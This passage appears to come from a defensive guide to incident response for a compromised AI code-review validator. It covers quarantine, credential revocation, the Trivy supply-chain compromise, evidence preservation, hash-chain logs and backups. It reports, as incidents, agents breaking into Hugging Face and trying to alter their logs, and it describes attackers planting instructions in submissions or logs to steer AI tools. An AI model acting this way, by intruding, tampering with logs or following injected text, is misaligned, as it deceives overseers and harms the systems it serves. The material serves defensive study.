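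The invented company needs a fence because otherwise two validators' verdicts may count. If the backup blocks a change but a forgotten gate still accepts approvals from the suspect, the change goes through. An approval can also arrive late. The suspect might approve a change at 10:00, and the gate might read the message at 10:05, after the backup has taken over.

One way to block a suspect validator's late verdicts is to number each validator's term of authority. For example, the suspect's verdicts might carry the number 7 and the backup's 8. Once the company raises the current number to 8, every gate rejects anything marked 7. Each term also needs its own signing key, so that the suspect cannot mark its verdicts 8. Before the backup starts, an engineer sends every gate a harmless test change with an approval marked 7 and checks that each gate refuses it.

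The suspect validator must also be unable to reach the controls. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) recommends an isolated control interface with higher privileges that keeps working during an anomaly. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for controlling AI agents through law and contract, describes an NVIDIA hardware design that monitors agents from outside the machine they run on. NVIDIA claims that when an agent tries to leave its boundary, the design can quarantine it within milliseconds. A bad verdict would not trigger this quarantine, because a validator can issue one without trying to leave its boundary.

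The Japanese institute also advises isolating the smallest possible unit. On the first day, the smallest safe unit is the whole validator, because the company knows only where its tests failed. Once it knows the cause, it can reasonably limit its distrust to the class of changes that raised the alarm.

### Isolating it or ignoring its verdicts

Under full isolation, the validator receives and sends nothing. Alternatively, it can keep reading real submissions while every gate ignores its verdicts. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend a similar approach for agents, called "risk-adaptive quarantine". The operator pauses the parts of the system that act, switches to a dry run, requires human approval, revokes short-lived credentials and restricts outgoing traffic, while preserving the session for investigators.

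Letting the suspect validator keep running produces evidence that isolating it can't. The company can compare its verdicts with the backup's on the same changes and see which kinds of changes it wrongly approves. If someone is steering it with text hidden in submissions, the company may learn how from the next one.

But the validator is still reading confidential code, and one overlooked connection would be enough to leak it. The people and AI tools that study its logs also read its written explanations, which could contain text that steers the tools. An intruder may notice that approved changes have stopped going live, and respond by behaving well or removing traces.

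Replaying old submissions to a copy of the validator in a sealed environment avoids most of these risks. The copy needs no working credentials and no outside connection. Replay can also be faster. In a week of live running, the company would receive about 14 dangerous changes of the kind the validator lets through, while the records of a 54-day exposure window would contain about 108. Replay can still miss an attack that depends on live conditions, such as instructions the validator fetches from an outside website.

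The company should isolate the original validator and replay submissions to a copy. Keeping the original running live is easier to justify when investigators have good evidence of steering and no sign that anyone has broken into the machine.

### Validators bought as a service

A company that rents its validator can change its own gates, hold its queue and control its connection to the vendor, but it can't stop the vendor's restarts or preserve the vendor's machine.

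That connection often runs in both directions. The company has a key for sending work to the vendor, and the vendor may have a key for reading or changing the company's code. Cancelling the first key stops new requests but leaves the vendor, or anyone who has broken into it, with access to the code. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises disabling a suspicious integration immediately, replacing the keys it could have accessed and watching for their misuse. It also recommends reversible containment, and reconnecting a vendor is usually simple.

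When a validator is rented, preserving the evidence depends on the vendor. The Coalition for Secure AI makes providers responsible for the model and the servers it runs on, and customers responsible for prompts, filtering and detecting incidents. It also wants contracts to define each side's role in an incident. The contract for a rented validator should require the vendor to preserve the exact model version, its settings and its logs as soon as the customer reports a suspected compromise. Otherwise, a vendor acting in good faith may erase the only evidence of the fault by fixing it.

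### What to do with the queue

About 1,670 changes an hour reach the invented company's gate. Suppose its restored validator can eventually read 50,000 a day, 10,000 more than arrive. It could then clear an hour's backlog in four hours, so the gate can fail closed for the first hour, holding every change while people find out what has happened.

In a longer quarantine, the company has to choose among changes. Suppose the quarantine lasts three days, and the backup and human reviewers together read 10,300 changes a day from the start. The company sorts changes by how much harm a bad one could do.

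| Consequence | Typical changes | Arriving per day | Normally blocked per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Login, payments, permissions, the release pipeline | 6,000 | 120 |
| Medium | Other features that customers use | 14,000 | 60 |
| Low | Documentation, internal displays | 20,000 | 20 |

The backup and reviewers read all the high-consequence changes and 4,300 of the medium-consequence ones, which leaves 29,700 changes unread. Under a mixed rule, the gate holds the 9,700 unread medium-consequence changes and releases the 20,000 low-consequence ones.

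| Rule | Backlog after one day | Backlog after three days | Released unread in three days | Of those, normally blocked | Time to clear the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail closed | 29,700 | 89,100 | 0 | 0 | About 9 days |
| Fail open | 0 | 0 | 89,100 | About 185 | None |
| Mixed | 9,700 | 29,100 | 60,000 | 60 | About 3 days |

The mixed rule leaves about a third of the backlog that failing closed does. It also releases about a third as many normally blocked changes as failing open does, all in the class where they should do the least harm. The true number of bad changes released could be higher under both the mixed rule and failing open, because the validator never caught them all.

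Anyone who knows the rule and wants to get a dangerous change through will try to make it look unimportant. The gate should sort changes by something fixed, such as which files they touch, and ignore the submitter's description. The company should choose the list of low-consequence files carefully, since a file that looks harmless may feed a critical system. It should also log every change released unread and be ready to reverse it.

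Held changes also go out of date. Each coding agent writes its change for the code as it stood at the time, so after three days many of the 89,100 held changes will conflict with the current code. The company can slow its agents until they submit only what the backup and reviewers can read. It loses the work the agents would have done, but it avoids a backlog of conflicting changes.

Other kinds of validator need different versions of the mixed rule. A chatbot's users won't wait three days for a reply, so an operator without a trusted content classifier might let the chatbot answer questions on a short list of safe subjects and refuse the rest. When an agent monitor is under suspicion, the operator can let agents read but require a person's approval before they change or send anything.

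In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, a framework for catastrophes in which AI systems escape human control, Gruetzemacher (2026) argues for failing closed when the safety mechanism is itself compromised, with disconnection as the default if an automatic circuit breaker can't be trusted. But he considers automatic breakers generally unsuitable for large-scale shutdowns of critical infrastructure, because a false alarm would do so much damage. The same reasoning supports a mixed rule wherever stopping the work could hurt people.

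### The Trivy compromise

The best-documented precedent involves Trivy, a conventional security scanner from Aqua Security. Trivy is free and checks software for known weaknesses, and many development teams run it automatically on their code. In 2026, attackers got into its release system, and Aqua's first attempt to shut them out failed.

The break-in began on GitHub, which hosts Trivy's code. On 28 February, attackers exploited an automated workflow there and stole an access token for a service account called aqua-bot (Lindin, 2026, *When the Security Scanner Becomes the Weapon*). The next day they temporarily made Trivy's code private, deleted several releases and published a malicious extension for a code editor. Aqua disclosed the incident and started replacing credentials.

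The attackers returned eighteen days later. The times below are in UTC and come from Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) and the Trivy maintainers' GitHub advisory, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026).

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 March, about 17:43 | Attackers redirect version tags in two add-ons, trivy-action and setup-trivy |
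| 19 March, 18:22 | A malicious Trivy release, 0.69.4, becomes available |
| 19 March, about 20:38 | Aqua identifies and, by its account, contains the attack |
| 19 March, about 21:42 | Exposure to the malicious release ends |
| 19 March, about 21:44 | Exposure to setup-trivy ends |
| 20 March, about 05:40 | Exposure to trivy-action ends |
| 22 March, 15:43 | Attackers publish two more malicious versions, 0.69.5 and 0.69.6, on Docker Hub |
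| 22 March, about 21:40 | Aqua's internal code repositories appear in public |
| 23 March, about 01:40 | Exposure to the Docker Hub versions ends |

Aqua's own containment time understates how long containment took. One add-on remained dangerous for another nine hours, and the attackers were back within three days. An operator should date containment from when the last affected component is safe, or it will underestimate how long it was exposed.

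A version tag is a label that points to a particular state of the code, and whoever controls the repository can move it. The attackers moved 76 of trivy-action's 77 tags and all seven of setup-trivy's. (Some passages in Aqua's account, drawing on the security company Socket, give the figure as 75.) Teams that had asked for an old version by its tag received malicious code instead. The attackers also copied the original authors' names, dates and messages, and set the release software to skip validating the malicious Trivy program.

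Users saw normal scan results because the scanner still worked. In the altered 204-line add-on script, lines 4 to 105 stole passwords and keys, and lines 106 to 204 ran the real scan. The malicious Trivy program ran its theft and the legitimate scan in parallel. Known-answer tests would therefore have passed. Ignoring Trivy's verdicts would not have stopped the theft, which happened whenever the scanner ran. Only cutting off the scanner's connections and credentials, or not running it, would have helped.

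Teams that requested trivy-action by the cryptographic hash of a safe version, instead of by a tag, generally received the code they expected. The exception was teams using a version from before 9 April 2025. Their copy of trivy-action was genuine, but it fetched setup-trivy by a tag that the attackers had moved, and a component's hash doesn't cover the other components it calls.

The sources disagree about why one tag survived. The GitHub advisory credits a setting that prevents releases from being changed. Aqua Security repeats this but also relays another explanation, that the tag already pointed to the code the attackers used as their base, so replacing it risked attracting attention. Aqua also warns that GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the poisoned tags, so the badge alone is weak evidence of safety.

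Aqua deleted the malicious releases, removed or corrected the tags, and restricted the automation, service accounts and tokens across its open-source projects. It also hired Sygnia, an incident-response company. The new activity of 22 March was discovered while Sygnia's team was getting started. The intruders used separately stolen Docker Hub credentials for that attack, so revoking GitHub tokens would not have stopped them.

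Aqua reports no indication that the attack affected its commercial product. It says it builds that product outside GitHub, with separate repositories, build systems, secrets and signing systems. The commercial version of Trivy also lags behind the open-source one and takes in new code only after a security review, so it never incorporated release 0.69.4. This is the company's own account, though Sygnia worked on the investigation. It is plausible, because a delay of even one day would have outlasted each exposure window on the list, although such a delay also postpones security fixes.

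The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, had to respond as a user of Trivy. According to its *Trivy Security Incident* (2026), only a few of its projects used the Trivy add-on, but on 20 March it announced that it was disabling every add-on it had allowed on the basis of the publisher's "verified creator" status on GitHub. It warned that builds might fail and told projects to request approval for the add-ons they needed. It also began checking whether the attackers had compromised its secrets or code.

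In effect, Apache chose to fail closed, and it blocked far more than the suspect scanner. Projects that had never used Trivy could lose a working build. But the Trivy incident had shown that a publisher's verified status was a poor reason to trust its code, and Apache could restore the add-ons one at a time. The approval process also gave people a way to get urgent work through, which any gate that fails closed needs.

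### Revoking credentials together

In their advisory, Trivy's maintainers trace the March attack to how they replaced credentials after 1 March. The work took a few days, and they did not revoke all the old credentials at once. An attacker with a token that still worked could have read the new secrets as the maintainers created them. The maintainers describe this only as a possibility, but Aqua confirms that the attackers kept access through credentials that remained valid.

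Replacing credentials one by one can leave an intruder's access intact even after most of them have been replaced. Suppose the invented company's validator could read 12 credentials, and the company replaces four a day. After two days, four old credentials still work. If an intruder holds one of those four, and it opens the store where the company keeps its secrets, the intruder can copy all eight replacements.

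A new credential is safe only if the intruder can't read it with any access they still hold. The company should list all 12, revoke them together, confirm that each old one fails, and only then create replacements from a machine the validator never had access to. Everything that relies on those credentials will stop working until the replacements are in place, which is a good reason to rehearse the change and keep the list current. A company that discovers its dependencies during the outage will be tempted to go back to replacing credentials one at a time.

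The list has to cover credentials on every service, as the Docker Hub attack showed, and any that someone could have created with an old credential. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a system in which revoking one credential would invalidate every credential derived from it, including those an agent had passed to its sub-agents. This would still take time to work, because a service refuses a stolen copy only after it receives notice of the revocation.

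Short-lived credentials limit the damage if the operator fails to revoke one. BoostSecurity Labs' *AquaSecurity's Trivy Supply Chain Compromise Incident Response Guide* (2026) recommends them for this reason, but acknowledges that an attacker can still steal one and use it before it expires. A token that lasted an hour would have expired long before 19 March. The operator also has to stop the suspect validator from requesting new credentials, or the short lifetime makes no difference.

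Aqua also told Trivy users who might have run a compromised version to treat every secret within its reach as exposed and replace it immediately. Deleting the malicious scanner would not stop the attackers from using secrets it had already sent them. They were already using stolen publishing tokens to spread a self-copying program through npm, a large public library of JavaScript code.

### Containing a system and eliminating the threat

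Gruetzemacher separates containment, which stops a system from operating freely, from "threat neutralization", which removes the danger. A contained system may survive and even keep running. He argues that lifting containment before removing the threat puts people back where they started. His framework is conceptual and concerns far larger disasters, but the Trivy case fits it well. Aqua removed the malicious files on 19 March, but the attackers still had a way in and used it on 22 March. OpenAI made a similar mistake in July when it resumed evaluations before its response leaders understood the agents' message board.

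Gruetzemacher also distinguishes circuit breakers, which act automatically and reset quickly, from measures that stay in place until someone has verified that an adversary is under control. The invented company needs its quarantine to do both. After a single alarm, it should work like a circuit breaker that clean retests can reset. Once there is evidence of an intruder or a harmful disposition in the model, it should stay in place until investigators have dealt with the cause.

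That cause may lie outside the suspect machine, in an intruder's stolen access, the route by which hidden instructions arrive, or copies of the same flawed model at other gates.

*Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that replacing the model may not end an incident. It recommends restoring network access and authority in stages, after new credentials are in place and tests have passed. Deleting the suspect instance on the first day would destroy evidence while leaving stolen credentials and other copies of a flawed model in use.

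## Preserving the evidence

The quarantined validator may hold the only evidence of what went wrong with it, and an engineer who reloads a clean copy can erase that evidence in minutes. Brezinski and Killalea (2002) described the same temptation in ordinary computing in *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving*, better known as RFC 3227. Reinstalling a system had become so quick that they called it the "easy option", while archiving evidence remained difficult. Investigators still often follow RFC 3227 when they decide what to save first.

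### What disappears first

Brezinski and Killalea tell investigators to collect evidence in order of volatility, starting with whatever will disappear first. On an ordinary computer, they start with the processor's registers and cache, then move on to memory, temporary files, the disk, and finally archive media. Memory comes before the disk because its contents may be gone within an hour, not because they matter more. NIST's *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* recommends prioritizing sources by volatility, likely value and the effort of getting them, because an investigator can't always collect everything.

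*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) proposes an order for preserving evidence from AI systems. The memory of the chips that run the model comes first because the next request may overwrite it, although the paper describes recovering this memory with current tools as largely aspirational. The assembled context, which is the full text that the model read for one case, comes second. An operator can get it only if the serving software recorded it at the time.

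The full context a validator read can matter more as evidence than the submission. The software around a code reviewer may add the standing prompt, the company's coding rules and some related files before the model reads anything. If someone hid an instruction in one of those files, the submission alone won't show it.

The table below adapts their order to a validator.

| Evidence, roughly from most to least fleeting | Question it answers | Who can obtain it |
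|---|---|---|
| Running memory and assembled context | Is an intruder's program running, and what exactly was the validator reading? | Whoever runs the machine, usually with capture tools already in place |
| Queued cases and verdicts in transit | What was about to go live? | The company, from its own gates |
| Logged inputs, raw outputs and scores | What did the validator decide, and how close was each case to the threshold? | The company, if it kept them |
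| Access and deployment logs | Who changed what, and when? | The company for its own systems, the vendor for the vendor's |
| System prompt, thresholds and gate settings | Had someone told the validator or the gate to act differently? | The company, although a vendor may add instructions of its own |
| Software versions | Did an update change the results? | Each party, for the software it runs |
| Weights, adapters and their hashes | Did someone change the model? | Whoever holds the model |
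| Training data and the model's history | Was the fault there from the start? | Usually only the developer |

An adapter is a small set of learned numbers that engineers load on top of a model's weights to change its behaviour. A swapped adapter is easy to overlook because the main weights still match their hash.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the shortest-lived evidence usually exists only if someone arranged to record it, while a provider often holds the evidence most likely to explain the cause, such as the weights and training data. The company that first suffers the harm may therefore have neither.

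Storage is a weak excuse for not recording a validator's cases. If each of the invented company's 40,000 daily cases takes 50 kilobytes, including the assembled context, raw output and score, the records take 2 gigabytes a day, or 730 gigabytes a year. That is less than the space needed for four copies of a model with 100 billion parameters, each of which takes 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

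The retention period matters more. If the company deletes logs after 30 days and discovers a compromise after 54, it has lost the logs from the first 24 days, which covered about 955,000 approvals. The Coalition for Secure AI advises operators to set retention periods when they design the system. For each call, it suggests logging details including the time, the caller's identity, the input, the output, any retrieved documents and an identifier that links records across systems. A validator's operator should also log what the gate did with each verdict, because the validator's log will look normal even if someone has tampered with the gate so that it treats escalations as approvals.

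### Which actions destroy evidence

The coalition advises making forensic copies before containment, and its list of containment measures helps explain why. For a language model with a memory, the list includes resetting that memory and purging the conversation history, both of which destroy evidence. But Brezinski and Killalea tell investigators to cut off outside ways of changing the system before they start collecting, because an intruder who is still connected can alter the evidence while it is being copied. The company can follow both pieces of advice if it sorts its actions by what evidence they destroy.

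| Action | Effect on the evidence | When to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Change the gates and hold the queue | None on the validator's machine | Immediately |
| Block connections | Ends live sessions, and may set off a program that wipes evidence | After copying memory, unless data may be leaking |
| Revoke credentials | May make the validator crash or overwrite temporary data | Right after blocking connections |
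| Restart the validator or let the platform replace it | Erases memory and perhaps temporary files | Only after copying is complete |
| Roll back, update or retrain the model | May overwrite weights, prompt and settings | On another machine |

The hardest choice is when to disconnect the validator. Brezinski and Killalea warn that disconnecting a machine may trigger a "deadman switch", a program that detects that the machine is offline and deletes the evidence. If the validator runs on a virtual machine, engineers can often copy its memory from the host before disconnecting it, without running anything on the suspect system. This also follows their rule not to trust the programs on a machine under investigation.

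OpenAI kept the storage when it took its compromised software service offline in July. Keeping storage preserves evidence such as the unauthorised account and changed settings that responders had already found, but a program that existed only in memory might have been lost.

A 2017 industrial case involved both memory and the wider network. That June, a safety controller, which halts an industrial process when something goes wrong, malfunctioned at the Petro Rabigh plant in Saudi Arabia. According to E&E News, specialists from the manufacturer, Schneider Electric, tested it on site and in their laboratory but found nothing very unusual. The plant restarted and ran until a more dramatic outage in August. Engineers looked more widely only after that, and found unusual traffic from the plant's IT network to its operational workstations.

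The malware injected a remote-access tool into the controller's memory, as a Schneider Electric security architect explained in Dark Reading's *Schneider Electric*. Unplugging a device can erase evidence stored in its memory, although this may not be why the June examination found so little. The clearer mistake was examining the device without the network around it. A company that preserves its validator's weights but not its access logs could repeat that mistake.

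### Why a replay may give a different verdict

Once investigators have a preserved copy of the validator and the original inputs, they will want to rerun a disputed case. A different verdict doesn't prove that anyone has changed the validator.

One reason is sampling. A language model usually chooses each word at random from a weighted list, so a validator might approve the same change on three runs out of ten and block it on the other seven. Engineers can turn sampling off by using greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most likely word.

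Even greedy decoding doesn't guarantee the same output each time. Homaei, Emami and colleagues (2026) ran into this in *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms*, which tests defences for drones whose schedules a language model sets. Servers handle requests in batches to save time, and the other requests in a batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers, and so the output.

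The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result, because it rounds after each step. On a machine that keeps only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, so the differences are tiny, but they can change which word the model ranks first when two are almost tied. The rest of the text, and the verdict, may then differ. Different hardware or a new software version can have the same effect.

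A silent model update is a worse problem, because the investigator may no longer be able to access the model that gave the verdict. The validator may also have read documents that someone has since edited.

Replaying a decision many times is more informative than replaying it once. Suppose the preserved copy approves a dangerous change in 90 of 100 runs, while the version the company originally accepted does so in 5 of 100. That is strong evidence that something changed between the two versions, although no single run shows what happened on the day. Small samples can mislead. If a copy blocks a change in all 20 runs, its true chance of approving that change could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 runs without an approval.

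Investigators need the record made at the time to confirm the original verdict, which is why the coalition recommends keeping raw outputs. A raw output can show that the validator returned "approve" at 10:05 with a score just above the threshold, and it includes any explanation the model wrote. That explanation can be wrong, so the output doesn't establish the cause of the verdict.

Homaei and colleagues made their experiment repeatable by storing the model's answer to each prompt and reusing it whenever the same prompt came up. This let them compare defences without random noise. For an investigator, the stored answers are equivalent to a good log, but replaying them doesn't show that the model would generate the same answers again.

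A stronger form of reproducible inference would make the calculation itself repeatable. The operator would fix the random choices and force the chip to add numbers in the same order whatever else was in the batch. Someone else with the same model, software and type of chip could then recompute a verdict and check it word by word. This normally makes inference somewhat slower. The operator also has to set it up before the incident, because even a careful replay can't recover the original batches if the server mixed requests freely.

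A company that rents its validator can't arrange any of this alone. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between an output and the exact model, configuration and retrieved material that produced it. They say the field still lacks this. Until vendors offer it, the company has only the vendor's claim that the model version named in the log produced the output.

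### A log that shows tampering

Recorded outputs are only as reliable as the log that holds them, and OpenAI's agents sometimes tried to alter their logs. NIST advises operators to forward copies of logs to a secure central server, where someone who controls the original machine can't change them. Anyone who can edit the central server, including a dishonest administrator, could still alter the copies.

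A hash chain makes such edits visible. The logger gives every record a hash that depends on the record itself and on the hash before it:

h_t = H(h_(t−1) || record_t)

Here H is the hash function, the two bars mean "joined end to end", and h_0 is an agreed starting value. Changing an old record changes its hash and every later hash.

In a toy version that is easy to check by hand, H is the remainder after dividing by 97, and the starting value is 00. Each record is a change's number followed by 1 for an approval or 0 for a block.

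| Record | Meaning | Previous hash joined to record | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1010 | Change 101 blocked | 001010 | 40 |
| 1021 | Change 102 approved | 401021 | 23 |
| 1030 | Change 103 blocked | 231030 | 73 |

Suppose an intruder tries to hide the approval of change 102 by editing the second record to 1020. Anyone who recomputes the chain now gets 22 for that record, but the log still has 23, so the edit is obvious.

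A more careful intruder would also recalculate the later hashes, changing the second to 22 and the third to 64. The forged log would then be consistent, so nobody could detect the forgery from the log alone. An auditor who had written down the original final hash, 73, an hour earlier would notice the mismatch immediately. The same precaution catches an intruder who deletes the last record, which leaves a valid but shorter chain ending in 23.

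The company therefore has to store the latest hash, with the time and the number of records, somewhere its own administrators can't change it. An auditor, a customer or an outside timestamping service could hold it. The hash is short, and in practice it doesn't give away the code or messages behind it. If the company deposits one every ten minutes, an intruder can rewrite at most about 280 of its cases without contradicting a deposit. (A real system would use a function such as SHA-256, because the toy one has only 97 possible results and a forger could soon find a match.)

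The chain can't show that a record was true when it was written. An intruder who controls the logger can write false records from the start, and a change that bypasses the logger leaves no gap in the chain. Comparing the log with an independent list of what went live helps catch changes that bypassed the logger. If the log has 39,800 approvals and the codebase received 39,803 changes that day, three changes went in without a logged approval.

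### What each investigator can find out

Dehghantanha and Homayoun divide an investigation into collection, preservation, analysis and reporting, and describe what the investigator can do in each phase at three levels of access to the system.

| | White box | Grey box | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical investigator | The model's owner | A company using someone else's model | A regulator or outside response team |
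| Can collect | Weights, training data and the records of how the developer built the model | Prompts, logs, settings and stored documents | Inputs, outputs and timing |
| Can preserve | Hashed and signed copies | Dated snapshots of things that keep changing | Transcripts and the version the vendor reports |
| Can analyse | Differences from a good copy, signs of a backdoor, links to training data | The route of an injected instruction, and replays of the parts it controls | Responses to test cases, and an imitation model built from them |
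| Can report | A fairly firm account of the cause | A partial account | A pattern of behaviour, with little certainty about its cause |

In their invented example, an AI financial assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The provider traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples, with high confidence. The firm that deployed the assistant shows, with medium confidence, that a suspicious document couldn't have caused the behaviour alone. The regulator can show that the behaviour was systematic but can't tell whether the fault lay in the model or its inputs, and the provider has since updated the model.

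"High confidence" seems generous for the provider's finding. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that methods for tracing behaviour back to training data are often approximate in large models, depend on assumptions and are hard for others to reproduce. They also say that nobody has yet evaluated their process across a set of real investigations. The division by access still helps an operator decide what to request from a vendor and how much to claim in a report. A company that runs an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) falls between the first two columns, since it has the weights but probably not the training data.

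The organisation with the best access to the evidence often has the most at stake in the findings. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI brought in the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. Three of their investigators worked at OpenAI's premises over a total of six days, according to METR's account as quoted by Pacifici (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. METR stated that, apart from exceptions it noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

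The outside reviewers had unusually good access, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period covers the intrusion but leaves out the first message board in May, the alert of 27 June and OpenAI's slow reaction on 19 July. The review could therefore test OpenAI's account of what its agents did much better than its account of what its staff did. An operator who commissions a review of a compromised validator should include the weeks before the alarm, when people may have missed something.

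### Custody, privacy and legal holds

Evidence is of little use unless someone can show that it has not been altered or replaced. The chain of custody records who found each item, who has held or examined it, when it was transferred and how it was stored. NIST recommends making one person the evidence custodian where possible.

At the invented company, the record might start at 10:20, when an engineer copies the weights and prompt and computes hashes of the originals and the copies. At 11:05 the custodian checks the hashes again and puts the copies into restricted storage. At 14:00 an analyst receives a second copy to work on, and nobody touches the first. The custodian shouldn't be someone who could have changed the validator. NIST suggests using an independent third party if a member of the response team may be involved.

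Brezinski and Killalea also want investigators to note how far each machine's clock differs from standard time. The company handles about 28 changes a minute, so if the clocks on its gate and validator differ by two minutes, investigators may mix up the order of more than 50 changes.

Custody is harder for evidence that keeps changing, such as a store of coding rules. The company can preserve only a snapshot of the store and should record exactly when it took the snapshot. If the company retrains its validator on past cases, it also needs to know which ones it used. The coalition recommends tracking how user inputs enter training data. Without such a record, the next version of the validator could learn from the current one's bad approvals.

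Detailed logging conflicts with privacy. A content classifier's log contains users' private messages, and a code reviewer's log may contain passwords that someone left in a file. Brezinski and Killalea advise that an investigation should not give anyone access to information they would not normally be allowed to see. The coalition asks for privacy controls on prompt logs. The company can encrypt the logged contents, require two people to open them and keep them for less time than it keeps the verdicts.

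Deleting a message would normally break a hash chain. To avoid this, the logger can store the message separately and include in the chain only a hash of the message combined with a random number. The company can then delete both the message and the random number without breaking the chain, but afterward nobody can judge whether the validator's verdict on that message was right. The loss is smaller when the validator reviews code, because the codebase usually keeps the approved changes.

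A legal hold is an instruction to stop deleting material that may be needed for a lawsuit or investigation. NIST says retention policies should allow for both legal holds and the destruction of unneeded data, and that organizations should preserve data when in doubt. The hold has to stop the automatic jobs that delete old logs, and it has to cover the vendor's logs too. If logs are deleted after 30 days and the company waits three days for a lawyer to define the hold, it would lose the records of its 120,000 oldest cases. An engineer should pause deletion when the quarantine begins, and the lawyers can narrow the hold later.

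Some operators will also have a legal duty to keep logs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point to the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to log events automatically and has rules on how long to keep the logs. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. An ordinary code reviewer would probably not count as high-risk, but a validator that helps decide who gets credit might.

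### How Hugging Face analysed its attack

So much evidence is hard to read through. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 recorded events left by the agents that broke into the company's systems. The company used its own AI agents to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the attackers had touched and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours, while such work usually takes days.

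Hugging Face first sent the log to leading commercial models, but the providers' safety systems blocked the requests. The log was full of real attack commands, and the safety systems couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. This also kept the attackers' data, including stolen credentials, from leaving the company.

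Hugging Face advises others to have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own machines before an incident. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, put it more strongly to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, arguing that responders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious material or get their accounts flagged. Delangue has a commercial interest because his business depends on open models. But the practical advice doesn't depend on his wider case for them, and the company says in its disclosure that it isn't arguing against safety measures on hosted models. Providers of hosted models could also solve the problem by approving known investigators in advance.

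In a later report, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face described about 17,600 attacker actions that it was "able to recover", so the true total may be higher. The company reconstructed the actions from the agent's logs on a code sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters covering 9 to 13 July. At one minute per action, a person would need about 37 eight-hour days to read them all.

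The speed is impressive, but the July disclosure gives no error rate, so it is hard to know how much the analysis missed. The invented company would depend on such a tool even more heavily, because it would have 2.1 million approvals to check from a 54-day exposure window. It should test its analysis model beforehand on the log of an old incident, including the material the model is most likely to refuse. It should also test a second model, in case the first is unavailable or unreliable.

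Even if a model doesn't refuse to read the log, text in the log can mislead it. An attacker who expects an AI investigator can put instructions to ignore certain events in a file name or an error message. The validator may have been compromised in the same way. Running the model on the company's own machines keeps the data private but doesn't prevent this attack. The coalition suggests running AI forensic tools in isolated environments, which limits what a misled tool can do, but the tool's conclusions may still be wrong.

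The company can check the model's conclusions by adding known events to a copy of the log and counting how many the model finds. It can also require the model to cite the raw record behind every claim, so that a simple program can confirm that the record exists. For the analysis, the company should use a different base model from the suspect validator's, since models with the same base may miss the same things.

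## Replacing it with a verified backup

The invented company still receives 40,000 changes a day after it quarantines the suspect validator, and it needs something else to judge them. It can choose from four kinds of replacement. The speeds below are also invented.

| Replacement | Changes per day | What it can judge | Faults it may share with the suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of the same validator | 40,000 | Everything the suspect judged | Weakness to the same hidden instructions, and any defect in the base model |
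| A different model | 10,000 | Most things, once engineers have tuned it | Some of the same blind spots |
| Fixed rules | 40,000 | Only patterns that somebody has written down | Very few, but they miss whatever has no rule |
| Human reviewers | 300 | Anything, including whether the rules themselves are right | Fewer, if they don't see the suspect's verdicts first |

The company's main backup should be a different model, because an earlier version of the same model helps mainly against tampering, and nobody knows the cause on the first day. An earlier version is the most convenient backup, since it works with the existing gates, runs at full speed on the existing machines, and behaves in ways the engineers already know.

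Fixed rules are programs that, for example, block any change that puts a password in a file. Hidden instructions can't change a rule's verdict. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) argues that such tools, along with formal proofs, can restore independence between checkers, but only for the kinds of fault they cover. Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, found this limit when testing five fixed rules for spotting fluent but false reports from an AI agent system. The rules flagged all six known bad reports and none of four sound ones, but they missed all four bad reports of kinds for which Wu had written no rule. The result is unsurprising, though the samples are tiny.

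Human reviewers are slow, but they can notice when the company's coding standard is wrong, which a validator applying that standard will miss. Ghanem warns that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it, so reviewers should record their own verdict first.

### Backups kept off, ready or running

A cold backup is a set of files in storage. It costs little, and an intruder in the production system may not be able to reach it. But it could take hours to start, and it may not work with gates that engineers have changed since they stored it. At 1,670 changes an hour, a four-hour start would leave about 6,700 changes waiting.

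A warm backup is already loaded on its machines, with a current prompt and its own credentials, but reads no submissions. It can take over in minutes.

A hot backup reads real submissions alongside the main validator, but the gates ignore its verdicts. It can take over almost immediately, and its disagreements with the main validator help reveal a compromise. The drawback is that an attacker's hidden instructions reach both validators, and a poisoned update may too if they share an update source.

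The company can combine these by running the different model hot on 10,000 changes a day and keeping an earlier version of the main validator cold, in storage that its production administrators can't alter. The cold copy becomes useful if investigators establish that someone tampered with the current version.

### The chance that both miss the same change

A backup that misses the same dangerous changes as the suspect is a poor replacement, however well it does on average. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities that the two validators miss a bad change. If their misses are independent, both miss it with probability *p*₁ × *p*₂. If the misses have correlation *r*, the probability is

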